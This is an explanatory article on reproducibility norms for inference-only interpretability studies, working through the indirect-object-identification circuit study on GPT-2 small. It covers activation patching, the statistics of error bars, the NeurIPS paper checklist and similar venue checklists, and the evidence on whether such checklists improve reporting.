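# Reproducibility norms for interpretability research: deterministic evaluation, reported error estimates and conference checklists

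## What reproducibility means for a study that only runs a trained model

Interpretability research tries to explain why machine-learning models behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's mechanistic branch as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Much of this work involves no training. Researchers run a trained language model on a set of prompts, change some of its internal values and record the effect on the output. Running a trained model is called inference, so this kind of project is an inference-only study.

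How easy it is to repeat a study that only runs a trained model depends on what "repeat" means. Such a study looks like the easiest sort of machine-learning experiment to repeat, since the model is a fixed file and the apparatus is a computer program. The question also matters in practice because NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a paper checklist on reproducibility and ethics, which includes a question about error bars.

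### One study, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The task suits interpretability work because a person can write down a rule that solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Researchers still use the task, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies it to the same model.

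The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. To generate text, a program can then draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always pick the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. The IOI study mostly skips this step and uses the logits directly, subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary".

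This logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues built prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The mean logit difference over 100,000 examples was 3.56, a value at which "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of examples, but that figure depends on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores the same model on IOI by whether it outputs the expected next token, and reports 79.7%. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures are only loosely comparable. Still, the model can rank "Mary" above "John" and "the" above both, and Wang and colleagues put the average probability of the correct name at only 49%.

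To find where in the network the answer comes from, the researchers need a second, corrupted prompt that keeps the form of the clean sentence but removes the clue. Wang and colleagues substituted three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the rule can't be applied.

Activation patching puts the two prompts together. It replaces an internal value of the model (an activation) with the value from another input, and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the routine:

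1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value.
3. Record how far the output has moved.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, breaking one at a time changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both.

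For corrupted values in a clean run, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component $e$ as the patched result minus the clean result:

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt, $M_e$ is the component's activation, and $Y$ is the output measure, the logit difference. If the clean run gives 4 and the patched run gives 1, the score is −3. The study computes this score for one component on each pair of prompts, then averages over all the pairs.

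The last step is to turn a long list of averages into a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that the researchers say carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this largely by hand. They started with three attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in the late layers, because patching them caused a large drop in the logit difference. They then worked backwards through the network and ended with 26 of its 144 heads.

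*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for circuits. Its program starts at the model's output, works backwards, and deletes every connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, the program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. A higher threshold generally produces a smaller circuit, so the published circuit depends on the chosen threshold as well as on the model.

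To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either set:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is a stern measure. Two circuits of 100 connections each that have 80 in common score 80/120, or 0.67.

### Three things "reproducible" can mean

A second team that wants to know whether the IOI study is reproducible might ask whether the same code gives the same number. They would download the script, the weights and the prompts, run the script and check whether the result is 3.56. Getting the same result from the same code, data and model is called reproduction. Its strictest form is bitwise determinism, where two runs give outputs identical to the last bit.

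A researcher might instead want to know whether the finding holds on new prompts. They would write new templates, and perhaps their own code, and check whether the same heads still matter. This is replication, which means getting a consistent result from new data or an independent implementation. The new figure is unlikely to be exactly 3.56, and the interesting part is how much it differs.

Researchers might instead keep the prompts and ask whether the finding holds under other reasonable analysis choices, such as measuring the probability of the right name rather than the logit difference, or using a different threshold. One complete set of such choices is called a specification. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies the search objective, the method of switching components off, the metric, the threshold and a few other settings, yielding 15,840 specifications for one small model on one task.

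These choices can change what a study finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the corruption method could lead to disparate results. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a case in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods were too different to compare. The two studies could have disagreed even if each team's code had reproduced its own result on every run.

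A yes to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence about the others. A script may return 3.56 on every run because it always reads the same prompts, and a sound finding may rest on a number that varies in the fourth decimal place from run to run.

The vocabulary does not help. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, use a tidy scheme:

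| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Reproducible | Robust |
| Different data | Replicable | Generalisable |

Even here, an independent implementation on the old data counts as a test of robustness, though other authors would call it replication. Elsewhere, the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" are reversed. Until 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer science, used "replicability" for a different team with the same experimental setup and "reproducibility" for a different team with a different setup. It then swapped the two terms to match usage in other sciences. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey centred on high-performance computing, finds that most published work in computer science still appears to follow the old definitions.

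*Stability is Stable* (2023) uses "replicability" for a mathematical property that an earlier paper introduced as "reproducibility". *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and concludes that they are not compatible. When a paper uses either word, it is safest to check what the authors held fixed.

### Describing the spread

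The result changes slightly when the prompts change. The logit difference averages 3.56 but varies from prompt to prompt, and the standard deviation measures the typical distance of individual values from that mean. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the mean itself, or how much the 3.56 would vary if the researchers kept drawing new sets of prompts. For $n$ independent prompts with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

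Suppose a hypothetical study measures 100 prompts and gets a mean of 3.56 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√100, or 0.2. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to about 0.006, but the standard deviation would stay near 2 because adding prompts does not make them more alike. An unlabeled error bar could show either quantity, and the two differ by a factor of 10 with 100 prompts and about 300 with 100,000.

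A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. A 95% interval around a mean usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, a multiplier that *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals* (Gundersen, 2021) derives from the normal distribution. In the invented case, the interval runs from 3.17 to 3.95. The 95% describes the method, which would produce an interval containing the true mean in about 95 of 100 such studies.

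The bootstrap estimates the same variability by repeatedly redrawing the data with replacement and rerunning the analysis. The computer draws 100 prompts from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average. After a thousand rounds, the standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error. This is useful for interpretability because it also works where no simple formula exists. Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts 100 times, ran the whole circuit search on each new set and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard index.

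All of this applies even if the model is deterministic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers tests of language models in general, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, also calls the score on a fixed set of items a noisy estimate of a quantity in that population. The population in the IOI study is unusually concrete because it consists of all the sentences that the 15 templates can generate. A standard error can't settle whether those sentences are the population of interest, as opposed to English sentences with indirect objects.

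### What can vary when nobody trains a model

A computer rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a graphics processor does not always add in the same order. The order may depend on how many prompts the processor handles at once. A system has batch invariance if this number does not affect a prompt's numerical result, and not every system has it. G-Research's *NeurIPS paper reviews 2025* notes that models using flash attention, a fast routine for computing attention, are nondeterministic. Differences this small disappear in an average over 100,000 prompts, but they can matter when they decide a discrete outcome, such as which of two nearly tied tokens greedy decoding picks or whether a component with a borderline score passes the threshold.

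A change of hardware can have the same effect. Pineau and colleagues assumed that moving an experiment to another computer was a small enough change to neglect, but that assumption does not hold for bitwise determinism.

Model and software versions change as well. The weights of GPT-2 small are in a public file, but a company that offers a model over the internet can change it without changing its name. Software libraries become outdated even when the weights stay the same. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, reran interpretability projects and traced many of the failures to loading the model or setting up the software environment, which left no new result to compare with the original.

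The prompts can differ in number, wording and names, and the corrupted prompts matter as much as the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two reasonable corruptions of the IOI sentence. Replacing the names without changing the grammar lets researchers use patching to find where the model represents the names. If they instead keep the names and change which one occurs twice, patching finds components that track the identity and position of the indirect object.

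Analysis choices include the metric, the threshold, the type of intervention and the level of detail (whole layers, single heads or single neurons). Some hardly look like choices, such as the order in which a program visits the connections. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which that order affected their program's result.

An inference-only study cannot vary the training seed, the number that starts the random-number generator during training and so fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers who train models commonly repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread of results. An inference-only study has one finished model, so it has no such spread to report. Its script may still use a seed to generate prompts, but changing that seed changes only the prompts.

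The exception is a study that also trains a small model of its own. This may be a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training either one reintroduces a training seed, and Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

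Researchers disagree about how much of this a paper should have to declare, and in what form. Pineau and colleagues argue that checklists improve papers, as they have improved safety in aviation and surgery. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, regards them as procedure and objects that no one has explained why, or whether, their statistical rules make submissions better. Bai and colleagues argue that reading a paper cannot establish whether its results are sound, and that checking them requires running the code. The view that a deterministic run needs no error bar is mostly implied. For instance, in its checklist answer, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) promises error information for all "non-deterministic results" but does not mention deterministic ones.

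## What NeurIPS and other conferences ask authors to declare

The NeurIPS paper checklist has 16 questions that authors answer about their paper. NeurIPS (2026) includes it in the submission template, so the answers appear in the same file as the paper, after the references and any appendix. The questions cover claims, limitations, proofs, experiments, ethics, societal impact, licences, research with human subjects and the use of language models in the research.

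Authors answer each checklist question Yes, No or N/A and add a justification of one or two sentences. If the checklist is missing, the organisers desk-reject the paper (turn it down without review). If the conference accepts the paper, the authors can revise their answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper.

The instructions differ on whether authors must justify an N/A answer. The template calls for a justification, but a justification is optional according to the guidelines page that NeurIPS had online in April 2026.

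NeurIPS uses the same checklist for papers that train models and papers that only run them. Questions 4 to 8 cover experiments, and much of their wording assumes training, so researchers reporting an inference-only study have to work out how each question applies.

### Information, code, settings and compute

In Question 4, authors state whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce the main results, to the extent that it affects the main claims. This applies whether or not they release code. NeurIPS does not require code, but every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". This can be code and data, detailed instructions, a saved copy of the model's weights or access to a hosted model.

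Detailed instructions would be enough to reproduce the IOI study. GPT-2 small is public, and a second team could write its own program from the 15 templates, the lists of names, places and objects, the rule for corrupting a prompt, the activations to overwrite and the output measure.

The guidelines under question 4 give examples for new algorithms, architectures and models, and a study of somebody else's model contributes none of these. Under the closest provision, access to a closed-source model may be limited, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". This works for a study of what a model writes but works badly for activation patching, because a hosted model that returns only text gives outsiders no way to overwrite its internal values. Authors with privileged access to such a model could still release the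 measured effect for every prompt, which would let others check the analysis but not the intervention.

Question 5 is about access to the code and data themselves. N/A is for papers whose experiments need no code, so it doesn't apply to an inference-only study. Authors may answer No, and reviewers can't reject a paper merely for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

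Authors who answer Yes should give the exact command and software environment, provide scripts for all the results (including the baselines, the older methods they compare against), and list any experiments the scripts don't cover. They should also explain how to obtain the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data. In a patching study, the generated data would include the prompts and the intermediate data would include any saved activations. The software environment deserves particular care because Bai and colleagues traced many failed reruns of interpretability projects to it.

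In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) adds that submitted code should ideally run on its own, and that authors must explain why if it doesn't, for example because it needs specialised hardware or paid software. The upload limit is 100 megabytes, enough for scripts and prompts but not for the weights of even GPT-2 small. In practice the script downloads the model from somewhere else, and the result depends on which version it downloads. Questions 4 to 8 don't specifically mention the model version, but under question 12, on licences, authors should state the version of any existing code, data or model they used.

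Question 6 covers the training and test details needed to understand the results, such as data splits, the type of optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), the hyperparameters (settings the researcher fixes in advance) and how they were chosen. For an inference-only study, which has no optimizer and often no data split, the details to specify are the metric, the threshold, the type of intervention and the source of corrupted prompts.

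Authors can answer Yes to question 6 if they fully describe their own specification and say why they chose it, without reporting results under any other. Authors who used only one of the 15,840 specifications in *Explanation Multiplicity* could give a complete answer without running the rest. The guidelines also do not mention decoding temperature, numerical precision or the number of prompts per batch, so authors who think these settings affect their results have to report them unprompted.

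Question 8 asks for the type of processor, the memory, the running time, the compute for each experiment and an estimate of the total. The answers mainly help readers judge whether they have the resources to repeat the work. An inference-only study often needs little compute, and the type of processor may be more useful to know than the amount of compute, because different processors can round differently.

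Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on preliminary or failed runs. This could reveal how much they tried and discarded, but it reveals rather little in circuit research. Once every component has a score, applying ten different thresholds to those scores takes almost no compute, so nine abandoned circuits would barely change the total.

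### Question 7, on error bars

Under question 7, authors state whether the paper reports error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. They should answer Yes if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments behind the main claims. The guidelines then list what the paper should explain:

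- **Factors of variability:** what varied to produce the spread. The examples are the train/test split, the initialization, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run under given conditions.
- **Method:** how the authors calculated the error bar, whether by a formula, a library function or the bootstrap.
- **Assumptions:** for example, that the errors follow a normal distribution.
- **Quantity:** whether the bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean.

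For an inference-only study, most of the difficulty is in stating which factors of variability the error bars capture. In the hypothetical study with 100 prompts, the standard deviation over prompts is 2 and the standard error is 0.2. If rerunning the script on the same prompts gives identical results, the authors could also report an error bar of 0 for the overall run. All three error bars are correct if the authors label them.

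The guidelines give only examples of factors of variability, so authors can name the test prompts as theirs even though prompt sampling is not listed. Drawing names at random from a list is also close to one of the examples.

The guidelines allow authors to report a one-sigma error bar, which extends one standard deviation or standard error to each side, as long as they say so. If authors have not verified that the errors are normal, they should preferably report a two-sigma bar rather than call the same range a 96% confidence interval. The two-sigma label is correct for any distribution because it only describes how the bar was calculated, but the range may not contain the true value 96% of the time if the errors are not normal.

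Authors should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, which easily occur when a model's accuracy is close to 100%. If a model ranks the right name first on 99 of 100 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so a two-sigma bar would run from 97% to 101%.

### How the question grew

The original question was much shorter. On statistics, NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) asked only whether authors had reported error bars, and its only example was variation across random seeds after several runs. In a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the program chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) presented the checklist as a way to build on the 2019 reproducibility programme and the 2020 impact statements, and wanted it to place minimal burden on authors.

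A year later, NeurIPS (2022) kept the question and added one sentence of guidance, which let authors answer Yes if they reported error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the main experiments. According to Recht, who compares the versions, the 2023 question also allowed "other information about the statistical significance" of the experiments. The detailed guidelines on factors, methods and assumptions followed in 2024 and remain almost word for word in the 2026 template.

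Recht puts the 2025 checklist at 3,800 words, twice the length of the original, with three times as many items. But the number of numbered or lettered questions has fallen from 18 in 2021 to 16 in the current form, so the growth is in the guidance under the questions.

The longer guidance made a real difference for inference-only studies. When the random seed was the only example, authors who had trained nothing could reasonably conclude that the question did not apply to them. The current guidelines list initialization as one of several possible sources of variation and require authors to state which source their error bars capture. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* promises error information for non-deterministic results in its checklist answer. That answer fits the 2021 question better than the 2026 one.

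### Which answer fits a study with greedy decoding

Suppose a team runs a trained model once with greedy decoding, reports averages over a set of prompts and gives no error bars. N/A seems like the right answer to question 7, since the run involved no randomness.

The template defines N/A in two ways. The general instructions let it mean either that a question is not applicable or that the relevant information is not available. The guideline under question 7 reserves it for papers without experiments. Running a model on prompts, overwriting its activations and measuring the output is an experiment, so under that guideline N/A is not a valid answer for a paper that does this.

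The team should answer No even though the error estimate is unavailable. If the general definition allowed them to answer "not available", any author without error bars could do the same, and No would be pointless. The template's own example of an acceptable No is a paper that omits error bars because they would take too much computation, so the information is unavailable there too.

The proper answer is therefore No, with a reason. The choice has little effect on the paper's chances, since neither answer is normally grounds for rejection. But later readers would wrongly conclude from N/A that there was nothing to estimate, when the authors had in fact left something out.

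The reason given for omitting error bars should cover the choice of prompts as well as the decoding. "We used greedy decoding, so repeated runs agree" explains why there is no error bar for reruns, if the runs do agree, but not why there is none for the choice of prompts. A fuller justification would add that the authors did not estimate variation across prompts and that their averages describe only the prompts they tested.

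Often the team could change its No to a Yes without running the model again, because it can calculate the standard error of an average over prompts from the result it already has for each prompt. The computation required is a better reason for answering No when the result is a circuit, because the bootstrap means repeating the whole search many times.

The answer is less clear when a team runs its script five times, gets identical results and reports an error of zero. The overall run is one of the listed factors, so the team could defend answering Yes. Whether the error bar is "suitably" defined depends on the claim. An error of zero suits the claim that the script prints 3.56, but not the claim that GPT-2 small uses 26 particular heads to complete sentences of this kind, because that claim covers sentences the team never tested.

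Question 1 covers part of this gap. It requires authors to confirm that their main claims match their results, and the guidelines add that claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalise. Question 2, on limitations, mentions approaches tested on only a few datasets or with a few runs. A team that reports a zero-width error bar and makes a broad claim could therefore satisfy question 7 but fall short on question 1.

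A paper may also make a claim about one particular prompt, or about a finite set of prompts that it tests completely. Such a paper has no sampling error to report. The accurate answer is "No", with that explanation, because under the guideline "N/A" is only for papers without experiments.

### What happens after a No

NeurIPS strictly requires the checklist but is lenient about the answers. According to the template, answering No or N/A is generally not grounds for rejection. However, a No to question 4, on the information needed for reproduction, "will not be perceived well by the reviewers" if the paper has experiments, and the same warning applies to a No or N/A to question 1. Question 7 has no such warning.

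NeurIPS tells authors and reviewers slightly different things about how much the checklist answers count. In the template, it tells authors that it will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In the handbook, it invites reviewers to "feel free" to use the checklist as a tool and reminds them that a No is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, which usually contains the code. They also don't have to check each answer against the paper or run the code, though NeurIPS recommends an isolated environment for anyone who does run it.

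Reproducibility affects the decision more directly through the score, which reviewers give on a scale from 1 to 6. A paper that 5 (accept) describes has good-to-excellent reproducibility, among other strengths, and inadequate reproducibility is one example of a reason for a 2 (reject). In its separate reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) says under clarity that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. Under quality, reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

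Neither the scoring scale nor these criteria mention error bars, but a reviewer can still object that 40 prompts are too few for the conclusion and lower the score for quality. Under the assurance about answering No, reviewers shouldn't penalize authors for admitting that an error estimate is missing, but they can still lower the score if the missing estimate leaves the main claim without support.

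Question 9 requires authors to confirm that their research conforms to the conference's Code of Ethics, which includes disclosing enough information to reproduce the results. In principle, violating the code can bring heavier penalties, including revocation of a paper's publication status. But the passage on reproduction is in a list of measures that the conference "proposes", and it seems unlikely that anyone would lose a publication over a missing confidence interval.

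Publishing the checklist answers probably puts more pressure on authors. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues only encouraged authors to include the checklist in accepted papers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2023) had authors enter their answers on the submission website instead of in the paper's file. Today any reader of an accepted paper can compare the answers with the text. NeurIPS added a track for reproducibility studies in 2026, so that reader may also publish the outcome at the same conference.

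### Other conferences

Several other venues adopted parts of the NeurIPS form, often from an early version. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, included the one-line question about error bars in its 2024 guidelines, with the random seed as the example. It encouraged authors to release code with a file explaining how to run it, but accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer.

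ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language processing conferences, has authors fill in a checklist and discuss limitations and societal impact in the paper. Its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two checklists from language research. The field had such checklists early, including the *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL 2021, a related conference.

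ICLR leaves more to the authors. For its 2026 conference, they could add a reproducibility statement that pointed to the relevant parts of the paper and did not count towards the page limit.

AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, has its own *Reproducibility Checklist*. In the 2023 version, authors marked statements about their paper, some of which allowed "partial" as well as yes or no. For the February 2027 conference, AAAI set the code deadline three days after the paper deadline.

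| Venue | Form | Error estimates and analysis choices |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Required checklist, published with the paper | Error bars, intervals or tests, with source, method and assumptions; how authors chose hyperparameters |
| ICML 2024 | List of questions in the paper guidelines | Error bars, for example across random seeds; how authors chose hyperparameters |
| ICLR 2026 | Optional statement | Authors decide what to mention |
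| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist that authors fill in | Largely follows the NeurIPS form of 2021 |
| NAACL 2021 | Checklist | Summary statistics for results from multiple experiments; number of runs, range of settings and selection criterion |
| AAAI 2023 | Checklist | Statistical tests for changes in performance; number and range of values tried, and selection criterion |

The differences in wording matter for a study that uses greedy decoding. A team with no random seed could easily conclude that it had nothing to report under the ICML question. The AAAI item is harder to dismiss because it covers any improvement or decrease in performance, and a patching experiment often measures a decrease. NAACL also asked for a clear definition of the evaluation measure, which matters on the IOI task because GPT-2 small's success rate depends on what counts as success.

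The older AAAI and NAACL checklists ask for more detail about analysis choices than the current NeurIPS form. NeurIPS asks authors how they chose their settings. AAAI also asked for the number and range of values they tried for each setting during development. If a team treated its threshold as one of these settings, it would have to disclose that it had tried, say, eight thresholds before choosing the one used for the published circuit.

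## The case for checklists and the data on their effects

A patching study can read like a complete paper even if it omits the source of its corrupted prompts. The authors may not notice the omission because they know the source so well, and a reviewer with several other papers to read may miss it too. People who favour checklists think that omissions like this make up much of the reproducibility problem, and that a reminder at the right moment would prevent them.

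Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) argue in *Reproducibility in NLP* that a checklist can remind authors what to report while leaving them free to decide how. They also expect it to matter a great deal to newcomers, who learn from the questions what a paper in the field should contain.

In their comparison with surgery, Pineau and colleagues cite a World Health Organization checklist for operating rooms that significantly reduced deaths and complications. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, is a closer precedent because it also concerns what authors write down. Turner and colleagues (2012) found that it made trial reports more complete on 22 items.

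Pineau and colleagues also cite Raff (2019), who tried to replicate results from 255 papers. Raff succeeded with 63.5% overall, 85% when the original authors helped, and only 4% when they did not reply. Many papers may be sound but omit details that only the authors know, which a good checklist would prompt them to include. Alternatively, authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help.

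Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced the NeurIPS checklist in 2021 because submissions had grown by roughly 40% a year for five years, and authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs put the questions in the paper template so that authors would think about them early in the writing. An author who sees the question about error bars a month before the deadline can still compute a standard error. Reviewers would also find every paper's answers in the same format and place.

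The chairs wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the soundness and limitations of their work. Documenting a gap is useful even if nobody fills it. If a paper has no error bars, readers have to guess whether the authors forgot them, could not afford them or thought them unnecessary, unless the authors answer No on the checklist and give a reason. Authors will admit gaps only if it is safe to do so, and the chairs planned to tell reviewers to reward candour about limitations. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) argues that self-reported answers cannot show that an experiment took place, but grants that better documentation standards help honest researchers avoid mistakes.

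If this argument is right, then once a conference has a checklist, papers should contain more of the necessary information, authors' answers to the checklist should be mostly true, and other people should find the results easier to reproduce. Easier reproduction is the goal, but researchers have studied it the least of the three. According to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of computational social science, most research on checklists and documentation has measured the quality of reporting rather than whether attempts at reproduction succeeded.

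### How much papers left out before checklists

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, provide the usual baseline. They took 100 papers from each of four conferences, the 2013 and 2016 meetings of IJCAI and the 2014 and 2016 meetings of AAAI, and analysed the 325 that reported empirical work. For each paper they recorded whether the authors had documented 16 items: five about the method (such as the research question), four about the data (such as whether the test set was public) and seven about the experiment (such as the hardware, the software dependencies and the code). Their broadest score averages the share of items documented in each group:

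$$R1D = \frac{\text{Method} + \text{Data} + \text{Experiment}}{3}$$

A paper with two of the five method items, one of the four data items and two of the seven experiment items would score 0.31. The average score was 0.24, and no paper documented every item.

That is a poor record, but the scoring was strict. Six of the items counted only if a paper mentioned them explicitly, so a paper could make its research question clear and still score nothing for it. Gundersen and Kjensmo also did not rerun any experiments, so their conclusion that most of the results are irreproducible goes beyond what they counted.

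A later replication study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), cites the survey as an indirect estimate that 26% of the research at the two conferences was reproducible. In the survey, however, 26% is the average share of the five method items that papers documented, not the share of papers with reproducible results.

The average score in the survey rose from 0.21 in 2013 and 2014 to 0.27 in 2016, mostly at IJCAI, before NeurIPS or AAAI required a checklist. If documentation was already improving, papers published after a checklist was introduced could score higher than earlier ones even if the checklist had no effect.

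### Whether authors report more

NeurIPS introduced three reproducibility measures at once in 2019. It expected, but did not require, researchers to release their code if their accepted papers presented new algorithms. It invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. It also made all authors fill in a checklist at submission and again for the final version. Pineau and colleagues report that the share of papers with code at the final version rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

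The code policy probably had more effect than the checklist. NeurIPS had already tried an early version of the checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, and fewer than half of them came with code. ICML, which adapted the checklist for its 2020 conference, only encouraged authors to submit code in 2019, yet 67% of that year's papers included it.

Magnusson and colleagues provide somewhat more direct evidence of a checklist's effect on reporting. They compared the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021 with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, which Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand. EMNLP was one of the four conferences and did not yet have a checklist in 2018. Of the ten items that both sets covered, eight were more common after the checklist was introduced, including summary statistics and hyperparameters.

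The later figures come from authors reporting on their own papers, while the earlier ones come from someone reading the papers, so the apparent rise could be due to authors overrating their work. The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, because the 2018 sample covered only experimental results, where more of the items apply. Magnusson and colleagues describe the increase only as possible, and they think it stalled because the answers hardly differed between conferences over the following year. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release code.

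In the 2019 NeurIPS checklist answers, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics in 87% of submissions, yet they marked error bars as not applicable in 36%. In 89% of submissions, they said they had described how they ran their experiments. The 89% and the 36% must overlap, so in at least a quarter of all submissions, authors said they had described their experiments but marked error bars as not applicable.

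Under the current guidelines, those authors would have to answer Yes or No. The 2019 figures are perhaps the best evidence that checklists reveal what papers leave out. Nobody would have known how common the habit was if authors had left out error bars without having to answer a question about them.

### What reviewers made of the answers

At NeurIPS 2019, 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission. At the language conferences NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, 17.0% of reviewers called them very useful and 59.9% somewhat useful. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the NeurIPS reviewers had no middle option and could also answer that they had not read the checklist.

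Reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 showed considerable interest in code. In 5,298 reviews, they noted that the authors had provided code. They looked at it in 2,255 cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 reviews, they wished code had been available.

Magnusson and colleagues also compared the checklist answers with reproducibility scores from NAACL and ACL 2021, where reviewers judged on a scale from 1 to 5 whether other researchers could reproduce or verify the results. Papers whose authors claimed to release code scored 0.30 points higher than papers whose authors said they did not, the largest gap for any item. Magnusson and colleagues summarise this difference as 8%.

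The score is a reviewer's prediction of reproducibility, made without rerunning the experiments. A link to code gives the reviewer a reason to rate reproducibility higher, whether or not the code works, so the finding may mostly reflect reviewers' belief that papers with code are more reproducible.

The ratings also depended on the kind of paper. Reviewers gave below-average reproducibility ratings to papers that described how they had collected new data, even though that description is an item on the checklist. Magnusson and colleagues suspect both that such papers are harder to reproduce and that the field undervalues work on data.

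Papers with more Yes answers on the checklist had higher acceptance rates. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of Yes answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups ($r^2 = 0.53$). It would be a much weaker predictor of whether a single paper is accepted, because averaging over a group removes most of the effect of other reasons why reviewers like or dislike a paper.

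A team with more time, people and computers can run the extra analyses needed to answer Yes on the checklist, and it can probably write a better paper too. In that case, Yes answers would be more common in better papers even though the checklist had not improved them.

Differences between authors can also hide a benefit. At NeurIPS 2019, authors from industry were less likely than academics to provide code with their first submission, but their papers were more likely to be accepted. Comparing acceptance rates without accounting for affiliation would therefore underestimate any benefit of providing code. Acceptance is also a noisy measure. In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent groups of reviewers assess the same tenth of its submissions, and one group rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

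### Whether the answers are true

At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the remaining cases. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that authors at the language conferences might have overstated to the same degree, in which case about a third of submissions there came with code, rather than 46%.

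Some authors seem to have treated the checklist as an obstacle to get past. At the four language conferences, 664 submissions, about 6% of the total, had Yes marked for every item. Their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below each conference's average, although more Yes answers otherwise went with higher acceptance. Reviewers seem to have judged the papers rather than the checklist answers, which may not always have been accurate.

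EMNLP published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 of them for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* In the main track, they found 2,074 "No" answers that needed a justification. For 45% of these, the authors gave no justification or one of at most ten words.

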